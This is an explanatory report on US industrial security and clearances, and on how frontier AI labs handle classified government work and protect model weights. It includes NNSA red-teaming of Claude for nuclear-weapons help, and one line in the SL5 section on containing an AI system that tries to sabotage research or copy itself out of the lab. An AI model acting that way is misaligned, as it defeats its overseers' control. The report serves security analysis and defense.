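# Security Clearances, Compartmentation and the Security of Frontier AI Labs

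## How the United States protects secrets held by companies

The United States government controls who learns its secrets mainly through security clearances and compartments. A clearance is a judgment that a person or company can be trusted with secrets, and a compartment limits who has access to a particular piece of secret work. Companies need both because they design and build many of the government's secret weapons, satellites and software systems. Since 1993 a single federal program, the National Industrial Security Program, has set the terms on which companies may see and store classified information.

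Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), have recently entered this system. They run models on classified networks, employ people with clearances and let government specialists test their models against secret knowledge. Foreign intelligence services would like to steal the models even if the government had never shared any secrets with the labs. This raises the questions of whether a lab can meet the rules that bind a defense contractor and whether meeting them would make the lab secure.

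A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers. Training is the long computation that sets the weights, adjusting them little by little until the model predicts its training data well. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a narrower body of data, such as a collection of intelligence reports, and it also changes the weights. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a user's questions, and it does not change the weights. A secret document in the training data can therefore leave traces in the weights, while one that a user pastes in at inference does not, though a copy may remain in the system's logs.

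### Levels, clearances and need to know

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, classifies national security information by the harm its disclosure could do. Information is Top Secret if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, Secret if the expected damage is "serious", and Confidential, the lowest level, if the order's standard of "damage" is met. Only government officials with written authority may make the original decision to classify information, and they must be able to identify or describe the expected damage. A contractor's employee who writes a report from classified sources must mark it to match them, which is called derivative classification, but cannot classify new information.

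A personnel clearance is the government's decision that someone may receive information up to a given level. An employer can request a clearance but can't grant one. The employee fills in a long questionnaire, the SF 86, investigators check records and conduct interviews where needed, and government adjudicators decide. Clearances go to US citizens, with narrow exceptions. Top Secret access requires a deeper investigation than Secret and Confidential access, which share one standard. *Security Clearance Guide 2026* (2026), from a job board for cleared workers, puts the usual wait at 90 to 120 days for Secret and 180 to 365 days for Top Secret. Automated record checks then continue for as long as the person stays eligible.

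Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Pentagon office that hears clearance appeals, said in March 2026 that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favorably, according to the *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system. The figure is weak evidence of lax vetting, since people who expect a refusal may never apply, but it suggests that vetting screens out few people and leaves most of the protection to other controls.

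Need to know is the most important of those controls. Under the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the regulation that governs contractors, a company may show an employee classified information only if the employee has the right clearance, has signed a nondisclosure agreement and needs the information to perform a classified contract. Whoever holds the information decides, case by case, whether the employee needs it. The NISPOM rule also requires companies to keep clearance requests to the minimum and forbids them to build up "a cache of cleared employees", so a company cannot use the clearance system to vet its whole workforce as a general precaution.

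### Compartments and nuclear secrets

For some secrets, the government requires people to be on a formal access list as well as having a clearance and a need to know. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that concerns or derives from sources, methods or analytical processes, and the Director of National Intelligence sets its access controls. A special access program (SAP) applies similar protection to a particularly sensitive project, often a weapon, and only a senior agency official with delegated authority can create one. Compartments restrict access within the existing classification levels, though people often mistake SCI for a level above Top Secret. Someone with a Top Secret clearance and approval for one compartment still has no right to see information in another.

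Compartmentation causes delays because each approval requires separate paperwork. Industry representatives complained at the March 2026 meeting that the military departments had left an inefficient SCI nomination process unreformed for over a year. A Defense Department official replied that an Air Force pilot project had cut processing times by 60 to 80 percent and recovered about $100 million a year in lost billable work.

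A different law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, governs nuclear secrets. It protects Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. The Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission grant their own clearances, L and Q, and the Secretary of Energy keeps authority over the information even when a defense contractor holds it. The clearances correspond roughly as follows.

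| Clearance | Depth of investigation | What it can open, with a need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Tier 3 | Secret and Confidential information |
| Top Secret | Tier 5 | Everything up to Top Secret; SCI and SAPs only with separate approval |
| L | Tier 3 | Confidential Restricted Data; Secret and Confidential national security information |
| Q | Tier 5 | Restricted Data and national security information up to Top Secret; the most sensitive quantities of special nuclear material |

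Millions of people hold security clearances. The *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), distinguishes between people who are eligible for access and people who are "in access". ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Security Clearance* (2021) puts that report's totals at 4.2 million eligible, of whom 2.9 million had active access. The *Security Clearance Guide 2026* gives a newer figure of 3.7 million at the end of fiscal 2023, citing a 2024 ODNI report. These counts include soldiers and civil servants as well as company employees.

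### Who makes the rules for companies

President George H. W. Bush created the industrial program in January 1993 with *Executive Order 12829*. Until then, several agencies ran their own programs, so a company that worked for more than one could face different sets of rules. The order put the Secretary of Defense in charge of a common manual. In December 2020 the Defense Department issued that manual as a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, and contractors had six months from February 2021 to comply.

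Five bodies enforce the rule, each for its own contracts: the Defense Department, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ODNI and the Department of Homeland Security. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) acts for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies, and covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of classified contracts across the government, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. DCSA does not control all the secret work a contractor may do, so a company with several kinds of it answers to several agencies. The Director of National Intelligence decides on access to SCI, the Department of Energy decides on access to Restricted Data, and the Secretary of Defense can remove a special access program from DCSA's oversight.

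### How a company becomes cleared

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government contracting office, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor it and show that the work requires classified access. Sponsorship can come as early as the bidding stage if bidders need classified information to write a proposal. A company cannot get a clearance just because it thinks one would improve its security or help its business. The rule also forbids companies to use their clearance in advertising.

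The sponsor sends its request to DCSA. According to a 2024 DCSA briefing for small businesses, officials check that the need is legitimate and the paperwork complete, look for early signs of risk and start clearing the key managers. As the law firm Cooley explains in *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, the company signs a security agreement with the Defense Department, the DD Form 441, and declares its foreign ties on Standard Form 328. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a job board's blog, that DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. The agency publishes no processing time.

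DCSA then judges the company against the conditions in the NISPOM rule's section on company clearances, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR). The company must exist under US law and operate in the United States or its territories. It needs a record of integrity in its business dealings and enough cleared staff to run a security program. Any foreign ownership, control or influence must not be so strong that clearing the company would go against the national interest.

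The people in three roles must hold clearances before the company can have one. The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility and cannot delegate accountability for it. The facility security officer runs the security program day to day, and an insider-threat official leads the company's effort to spot trusted people who might steal or leak. The senior management official appoints the other two, and in a small firm one employee may fill more than one role.

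Other powerful people, such as directors and large shareholders, must either get cleared or be formally excluded. To exclude someone, the board passes a resolution stating that the person will have no access to classified information and does not hold a position from which they could adversely affect the company's classified work. A board can easily affirm this about a passive investor, but would struggle to do so truthfully about a founder who controls most of the votes and is involved in everything.

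If all this succeeds, DCSA grants the facility clearance, which covers the company up to a stated level. The clearance applies to a legal entity more than a building, and DCSA processes a parent and its subsidiary separately. Officials can also grant two narrower clearances, an interim one while investigations continue and a limited one for a single contract. For a limited clearance, the sponsoring agency must explain its compelling need and accept the risk in writing. A clearance lasts until the government withdraws it, which it may do simply because the company no longer needs access.

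### Rooms and computers

A facility clearance lets a company see secrets, but the company needs separate approval to keep them on its own premises, and many never seek it. Agency officials cited by GAO count about 8,000 of these "access elsewhere" facilities, whose employees do their classified work at government sites or in another contractor's building.

Companies that store secrets must meet stricter physical requirements for more sensitive material. Ordinary classified papers go into government-approved safes. Material too large or awkward for a safe goes into a closed area, a room that must meet separate construction and access standards. According to the ISOO minutes, contractors have been able to approve their own open storage areas since January 2026 if they follow DCSA's procedures.

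Staff may store, discuss or process SCI only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that a government official has accredited for that purpose. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), a 2010 order from the Director of National Intelligence, governs these facilities. The standards under the directive cover walls, doors, locks, alarms, how much sound escapes, and whether electronic equipment gives off signals that someone outside could read. Personal phones normally stay outside. At the March 2026 meeting, an industry representative said accreditation usually takes 12 to 18 months.

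Congress has tried to shorten the wait for small contractors and universities. A pilot program in the 2025 defense authorization act lets them do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems, so they don't have to build their own cleared facilities.

Computers need a separate approval. The company names a qualified manager for its classified systems and documents their security controls. DCSA specialists review the documents, and a government official authorizes the system to process secrets. An authorized computing environment with no connection to ordinary networks is called a classified enclave. In March 2026 the industrial program had about 4,550 active classified systems, and DCSA took an average of 64 days to authorize a system, within its 90-day limit.

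If classified data gets onto a machine that isn't approved for it, the agency that owns the data decides whether technicians may clean the drive or must destroy it. Cleaning solid-state drives remains a problem, and industry representatives reported in March that work on a government-wide solution had stalled. The Defense Department's representative asked them for examples from data centers, where a single spill could affect a lot of expensive hardware.

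### Inspections

After a company joins the program, DCSA inspects it. Defense Department guidance sets a baseline of one security review every 12 or 18 months, and the agency may come unannounced. Inspectors can examine any area under the contractor's control and interview its employees. The company must also inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior manager must certify in writing that it did so and corrected any problems it found. A company that will not or cannot protect secrets can lose its clearance. A milder sanction, invalidation, bars it from new classified contracts but lets existing work continue if the customer agrees.

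DCSA has far too few inspectors for the more than 12,500 cleared facilities it oversees, which belong to a smaller number of companies. GAO found that the agency had 479 people on this mission in fiscal 2025 and carried out 4,634 security reviews. That was up from 49 reviews in 2021, when the pandemic stopped most visits, but most sites still go without a review in a given year. In 2023 DCSA reported that it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry properly. It asked for several hundred more staff, but by September 2025 the Pentagon office that oversees it had adopted none of the options it proposed.

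DCSA officials told GAO that inspectors find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities for every year a review is delayed. Some of that increase may reflect which sites the agency chooses to postpone, and GAO did not test the ratio. But participants in 10 of GAO's 12 focus groups with DCSA field staff also named long gaps between reviews as a source of risk. Between reviews, a typical company's security therefore depends mainly on the program its own staff run.

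### Sensitive information that is not classified

The government also protects a large body of unclassified information, known as controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is information that the government holds, or that a company creates or holds on its behalf, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. Export-controlled engineering drawings are a common example. People do not need a clearance to see CUI, and its rules are separate from the NISPOM rule, although DCSA inspectors may check CUI when they visit a cleared company.

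The Defense Department uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to verify, through self-assessment or outside audit, that contractors protect sensitive unclassified information on their own networks. The department grades cloud computing services by Impact Level. Level 5 is for the more sensitive unclassified data, and level 6 is for data up to Secret. Officials use level 7 for Top Secret and more closely held work.

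In July 2026 the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, announced a 60-day review of CMMC (Edwards, 2026, *Kirsten Davies*). By the end of August the department had suspended the second phase of requirements, due on November 10, but left the first phase of self-assessments in place (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*).

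Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and that neither came from the government nor was made for it. Model weights that a lab trains for its own commercial use are normally neither CUI nor classified.

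## How classified information reaches AI labs today

In most arrangements between AI labs and the US government, the lab never holds classified documents. The government keeps them on approved systems and brings the model to those systems. The arrangements differ in whose computers run the model and whether anyone from the lab can see what users type into it.

| Arrangement | Where the secrets are | Who at the lab may see them |
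|---|---|---|
| Lab delivers a model to a government computer | On the government's own machine | Nobody, in principle |
| Lab runs its model in a classified cloud | On accredited cloud servers | Cleared engineers and researchers |
| Government experts test a model | In the experts' secure environment | Nobody |
| Lab clears its own staff for classified projects | At government sites or in approved rooms | Cleared employees who need to know |
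| Government trains a copy of the model on secret data (a plan) | In an accredited data center, and possibly in the weights | Cleared employees, in rare cases |

### Models on government computers

In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model. Venado spent its first year on unclassified research, on subjects such as materials and the energy grid, before the laboratory moved it to a classified network earlier in 2025. Researchers at all three laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, share the machine. According to NNSA (2025), they plan to study how plutonium ages and guardrails against biological threats, among other topics.

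A computer on a classified network cannot send queries to OpenAI's servers over the internet, so Venado must hold its own copy of o3's weights. The secrets stay on a government machine among people the Energy Department has cleared, and OpenAI does not need to see them. They do not enter o3's weights either, because Venado only runs the model and does not train it. OpenAI has to trust Los Alamos to guard a copy of a valuable commercial model.

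A delivered copy also stays the same until someone brings in a newer one, and the leading model changes every few months. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes a memorandum of understanding that the company and the department signed in December 2025. The memorandum sets up a way to share information and discuss projects, and leaves the terms of each project to later agreements.

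### Models in classified clouds

The military also uses models through the cloud, on servers that a commercial provider runs and the government has approved for secret data. Anthropic was the first lab to offer models this way. In November 2024 it formed a partnership with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, to offer its Claude models to US intelligence agencies, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The Defense Department also used Claude for classified work through Palantir. Fortune (2026) describes a handful of such intermediaries, which do the technical work that lets agencies use commercial models without exposing secrets. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded one of them, put the market at about $2 billion.

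In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Early in 2026 it tried to extend this work across its classified networks and to get the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused those terms. OpenAI reached a deal, which it announced on February 28 in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), using the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

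Under the agreement, OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, and the company keeps control of its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring programs around the model. OpenAI does not supply versions without safeguards or install models on devices in the field, where someone might use them to steer weapons. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government's users, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. The contract allows use for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently control autonomous weapons where law or policy requires a human to decide.

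On March 2 the two sides amended the deal to ban intentional surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought personal data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. These agencies handle much of the government's compartmented intelligence.

OpenAI argues that running its own filters lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits. This is harder with classified work than on a commercial service. If a filter copies a classified prompt into an alert, the alert is classified at the same level, so only cleared employees with a need to know may read it, not OpenAI's ordinary safety team. The check therefore depends on how many such employees there are, how skilled they are and what they can access.

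Outsiders know the terms mainly from OpenAI's own summary, and part of the record is in dispute. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. One heavily redacted version calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", and a separate document shows that both sides agreed on February 6 to a version with the same number. OpenAI says that the text was an early draft and that the company rejected the clause. A Justice Department lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the statement hours later. The papers show that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, but they predate the February 28 announcement, so they do not show that OpenAI broke its public promise.

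In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* lists them as SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the two grades for classified data. The announcement did not make clear which companies were already authorized to run their systems at those levels and which were still seeking authorization, so signing an agreement is weak evidence that a company has passed the government's security checks.

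Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said the new suppliers offered both proprietary and open source models. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so the government has no company secret to protect when it runs one, but it still has to protect the questions users ask and the model's answers.

The Pentagon's best-known AI service, GenAI.mil, handles nothing more sensitive than controlled unclassified information. It launched in December 2025, and the department said in May that 1.3 million of its personnel had used it.

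### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and the company refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

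The department missed that September 2 deadline. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Palantir's work, including the Maven system for analyzing military intelligence, had moved months earlier. He also said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether, according to a Spanish-language BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

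The department made the designations under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive branch since 2018.

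The dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, so a lab with perfect security could have lost the same work. A lab that builds cleared teams and approved rooms for one customer also takes on the commercial risk of losing that customer's work over such a dispute.

### Testing models against nuclear secrets

A lab can benefit from classified information that it is not allowed to see. For example, testing whether a chatbot gives useful help to someone building a nuclear bomb requires knowledge of how bombs work, which US law restricts. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) therefore arranged for the agency's experts to question the model in a secure setting and tell the company only what they are allowed to share.

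The work began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios reported that the NNSA's specialists were "red teaming" the model, or trying to make it misbehave, and that Anthropic believed this to be the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run through February 2025. Anthropic did not publish what the testers found, so outsiders cannot tell how much help the models gave.

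After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a defense, which Anthropic described in August 2025. The NNSA listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the signs with Anthropic's team. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into these two kinds.

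The two sides then had to test the classifier without exchanging secrets or users' private conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the artificial prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

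In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a miss, these figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were concerning. A set of 300 would then contain about 80 harmless prompts and about 220 concerning ones, of which the classifier would have missed about 11.

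Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that a classifier rarely raises false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in eleven chance of getting all eighty right. Small error rates matter because nearly every conversation on a real service is harmless. If one conversation in a thousand were concerning and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would raise about ten false alarms for every real case.

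Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, and it flagged harmless conversations about nuclear weapons when events in the Middle East put the subject in the news. A second step, in which a model summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Catching those prompts is better evidence that the classifier works than the artificial test, though Anthropic did not say how many such cases there were.

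This arrangement protects secrets well because the NNSA decides what leaves the secure setting, but it also makes Anthropic depend on the agency's judgment. If the clearest signs of a weapons project are secret, the NNSA presumably left them off the list, and Anthropic cannot know what is missing.

### The Commerce Department's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, tests models for national security risks more broadly. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Trump administration's priorities.

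The new agreements allow testing in classified environments, as Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports. Government experts can therefore compare a model's answers with classified information in other fields, as the NNSA does for nuclear weapons. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the center had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that labs also supply versions with reduced safeguards.

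Versions of a model that do not refuse requests help testers measure what it can do, and a thief would value them for the same reason. Testers in a classified environment need a copy of the weights running on approved computers, which may belong to the government or a cloud provider. The lab learns no classified information from this, but more people and machines have access to weights it needs to protect.

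### Clearing the lab's own staff

OpenAI's cloud agreement depends on cleared employees, and the company has set up an Industrial Security team to manage them. According to OpenAI's job notice *Personnel Security Specialist*, the specialist processes clearance checks, access requests, briefings and visit requests, and keeps records in the government's clearance databases. The notice mentions "a high-volume case queue". Candidates must know the NISPOM rule, hold Top Secret eligibility and have current access to sensitive compartmented information. OpenAI prefers candidates with experience in special access programs.

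These are routine duties at a defense contractor. The job includes supporting the self-inspections that cleared companies must carry out and keeping records in the system the government uses to track cleared facilities. That suggests some part of OpenAI already has a facility clearance or expects one soon. A job notice cannot show the clearance's level or whether the company may store classified material in its own offices. The visit requests suggest that at least some of the work takes place at government sites.

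Here, unlike in the testing arrangements, classified information reaches the lab's employees. Someone who has read classified material for a military project may return the next day to work on a commercial model, still bound by the nondisclosure agreement. The lab depends on that person's discretion and on its own insider-threat program, as any cleared contractor does.

### The plan to train on classified data

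All these arrangements keep secrets out of a model's weights. However, in March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a defense official, that the Pentagon was discussing having AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The department's earlier contracts of this kind covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

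Technicians would bring a copy of a company's model into a data center accredited for classified projects and train it there on material that could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Before using any classified data, the department planned to measure how well the models did with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

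By September 2026 the Pentagon had added government-tuned versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil. That platform is limited to unclassified data, so the new models are not evidence that training on classified data has begun.

The plan would keep the documents as secure as the data center, but a model trained on them may be able to repeat parts of them, and the rules on classified documents fit such a model awkwardly. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports a warning from Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that a single model serving the whole department could reveal secrets to people without the clearance to see them. Mehta was not worried about a leak to the public, since only the military would use these versions. Unless the department built a need-to-know check into the surrounding system, a model trained on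 a secret document could reveal its contents to anyone with access to the model.

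## Four positions on how labs should be secured

Specialists who write about AI security mostly agree that today's frontier labs could not keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, but they disagree about the remedy. Some want the government to clear labs the way it clears defense contractors, and others want the most sensitive work moved into government-run facilities. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, is writing rules for model weights that go beyond what contractors must do. A group that includes Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, thinks a lab would cripple itself trying to stop a superpower's spies and should concentrate on terrorists and disloyal employees.

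Most of these writers measure security on the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organization. A lab at SL1 can stop amateurs, and one at SL3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A lab at SL5 could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

### Clear the labs like defense contractors

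*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting facility and personnel clearances to private AI labs. The paper ranks priorities for the whole field and includes a section on government background checks. These would cover people who handle model weights, training data, source code or unpublished methods, even if none of it is classified.

An ordinary employer's check confirms little more than a person's criminal record and past jobs. Government investigators also look at finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media to learn whether someone could be bribed, blackmailed or recruited. Lying to them can bring legal penalties, while lying to an employer usually leads only to losing the job.

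Gekker and colleagues give two examples of the threat. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs to get remote IT jobs at US companies, and a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. The North Korean cases support the proposal better, because investigators who interview references would probably expose a false identity. It is less clear that a clearance investigation would have flagged the engineer, whose identity and career were real.

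Clearances would also let the government warn labs about specific threats. Intelligence agencies may know which companies a foreign service is targeting and how it approaches their staff, but they can share classified details only with cleared people. A lab with no cleared staff cannot receive such a warning in full or bid on classified contracts.

Under this proposal, the government could either grant clearances to researchers in sensitive roles or use parts of the clearance investigation, such as a check for ties to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. The second option fits present law better, because the NISPOM rule reserves clearances for people who need classified information to do their work, and a researcher who guards commercial weights may never need any. Gekker and colleagues accept that Congress would have to provide new authority. They cite Section 1627, a proposal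 for the 2026 defense authorization act, which would set security requirements for companies that sell AI to the Defense Department but would not cover a lab with no defense business.

They also acknowledge drawbacks. Labs would need experienced facility security officers, repeated checks on existing staff and probably help from outside firms. Overly strict rules could slow research, deter top talent and leave important work dependent on a few approved people. The section does not estimate how large these losses would be.

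In the paper's expert ranking of AI security priorities, background checks did not make the top ten for importance. They came tenth for cost-effectiveness, which combines importance, effort and how much others are already doing. Fourteen people scored the priorities at a workshop, and seven others judged how hard each would be to carry out.

Some of the authors have a commercial interest in the paper's advice. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to labs and governments, and Lahav and Omer Nevo hold equity in it. Irregular also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The authors disclose that the company could profit from their recommendations on red teaming, audits, public-private partnerships and security standards. They do not list background checks, although the section on background checks calls for more work on SL5 standards.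 Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for AI agents, which has little to do with clearances. The commercial interest is therefore a stronger reason for caution about the audit proposals than about clearances. RAND gave the full disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias.

### Keep secret work in government facilities

A classified enclave lets the government secure one place instead of every office of every company. The secrets never reach a lab's ordinary computers, so weaknesses in those computers cannot expose them. The approach also suits DCSA, which cannot inspect most cleared facilities in a given year.

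Nuclear experts' testing of Claude and Los Alamos's use of o3 both follow this logic and show its limit. Los Alamos can guard its copy of o3 as carefully as its weapons data, but OpenAI still has the original, so a thief can try to steal the model from the company instead. An enclave for government work protects the government's secrets but does little to protect the lab's unless the lab also trains and stores its models there.

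*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a project on that scale. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would jointly pay for the computing clusters that train frontier models. The clusters would be on US soil, and the US national security community would run their physical, cyber and personnel security. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter program, which the United States leads while allies share the cost and get access according to their contribution. Belfield acknowledges that the program became notorious for delays and overspending.

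*AI Security Priorities* supports government-run sites as well as clearances for labs, and its section on public-private partnerships offers two reasons for giving the government this job. The first is that only a government has the legal powers to run sites with classified protections and mount counterintelligence operations against foreign spies. Gekker and colleagues estimate that labs could reach SL3 with their own money in about a year and SL4 in two to three, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active help from the security agencies. The second is that companies will buy too little security, because each extra layer costs them more than the last while much of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. *AI Security Priorities* suggests starting with the Energy Department's laboratories, which already protect Restricted Data and special nuclear material.

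Belfield adds that SL4 or SL5 would require practices so unpopular that no company is likely to adopt them unless its rivals must do the same. Some of these practices, such as refusing to hire noncitizens, could be illegal discrimination for a private employer unless the government requires them.

Belfield's paper ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. For security, it puts a purely national project first, an allied one second and private companies last. Belfield still prefers the allied project because it would spread the cost, look more legitimate and give rival states less reason to fear a surprise attack, but ranks it the least feasible. A famous example supporting the security objection to allies is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship who spied on the Manhattan Project for the Soviet Union. Belfield replies that Americans spied on the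 project too, and that the United States already shares its most sensitive intelligence with close allies.

Much of the burden would fall on the people doing the work. They might have to disclose their finances and drug habits, get approval to attend foreign conferences, and work in cramped rooms without windows, phones or Slack. Belfield expects this to severely hurt recruitment, retention and the speed of research. A government program could not easily replace those who leave because, as ClearanceJobs notes in a discussion of the Intelligence Authorization Act, most AI talent works in the private sector.

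Secrecy can also let mistakes go unchallenged. Belfield partly blames it for the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and built more weapons in response. The proposed remedies are a culture of internal argument, protection for whistleblowers and oversight by Congress and the courts.

### Build stricter protection around the weights

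The contractor rules protect classified information, which normally does not include a lab's own commercial model. The SL5 Task Force therefore starts with the model and asks what would stop the most capable thieves from stealing it.

Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the project, which began in March 2025 within the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft of its rules, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They assume an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years, with up to $1 billion and skills well ahead of anything public. They argue that a state would make that effort when a lab comes close to automating AI research, because a stolen model could then help the state build better models and would be worth far more than a chatbot.

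Besides the weights, the draft covers research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, data that an attacker could poison before training, and outputs that a competitor could use to copy the model. Some of the measures would also help contain an AI system that tried to sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab, although the draft has no controls specifically for that.

Thiergart and colleagues take many of their rules from the government. They use the SCIF construction standards, plan to build on the controls for Impact Level 6, and add measures of their own, such as a physical cap on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. But the company takes over the government's role. Its security chief or site manager approves the secure rooms, and staff hold one of five company "sensitivity levels" instead of a clearance.

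The lowest sensitivity level covers ordinary corporate access and the highest covers custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a form modeled on the government's SF 86, and the company checks the answers against sources a private employer may lawfully use. At the middle level, staff must report foreign contacts. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and their references. Only custodians may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A lab can do all this without a government sponsor or classified contract. The top level can in principle include noncitizens, though the Task Force has not settled how to screen them.

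This is the strictest of the four approaches on paper, but it lacks the government's information and inspectors. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and ask whether labs will need classified contracts or new laws to get adequate checks. They also leave open whether a company's approval of its own rooms gives real assurance. A defense contractor, by contrast, has to satisfy DCSA, a government agency.

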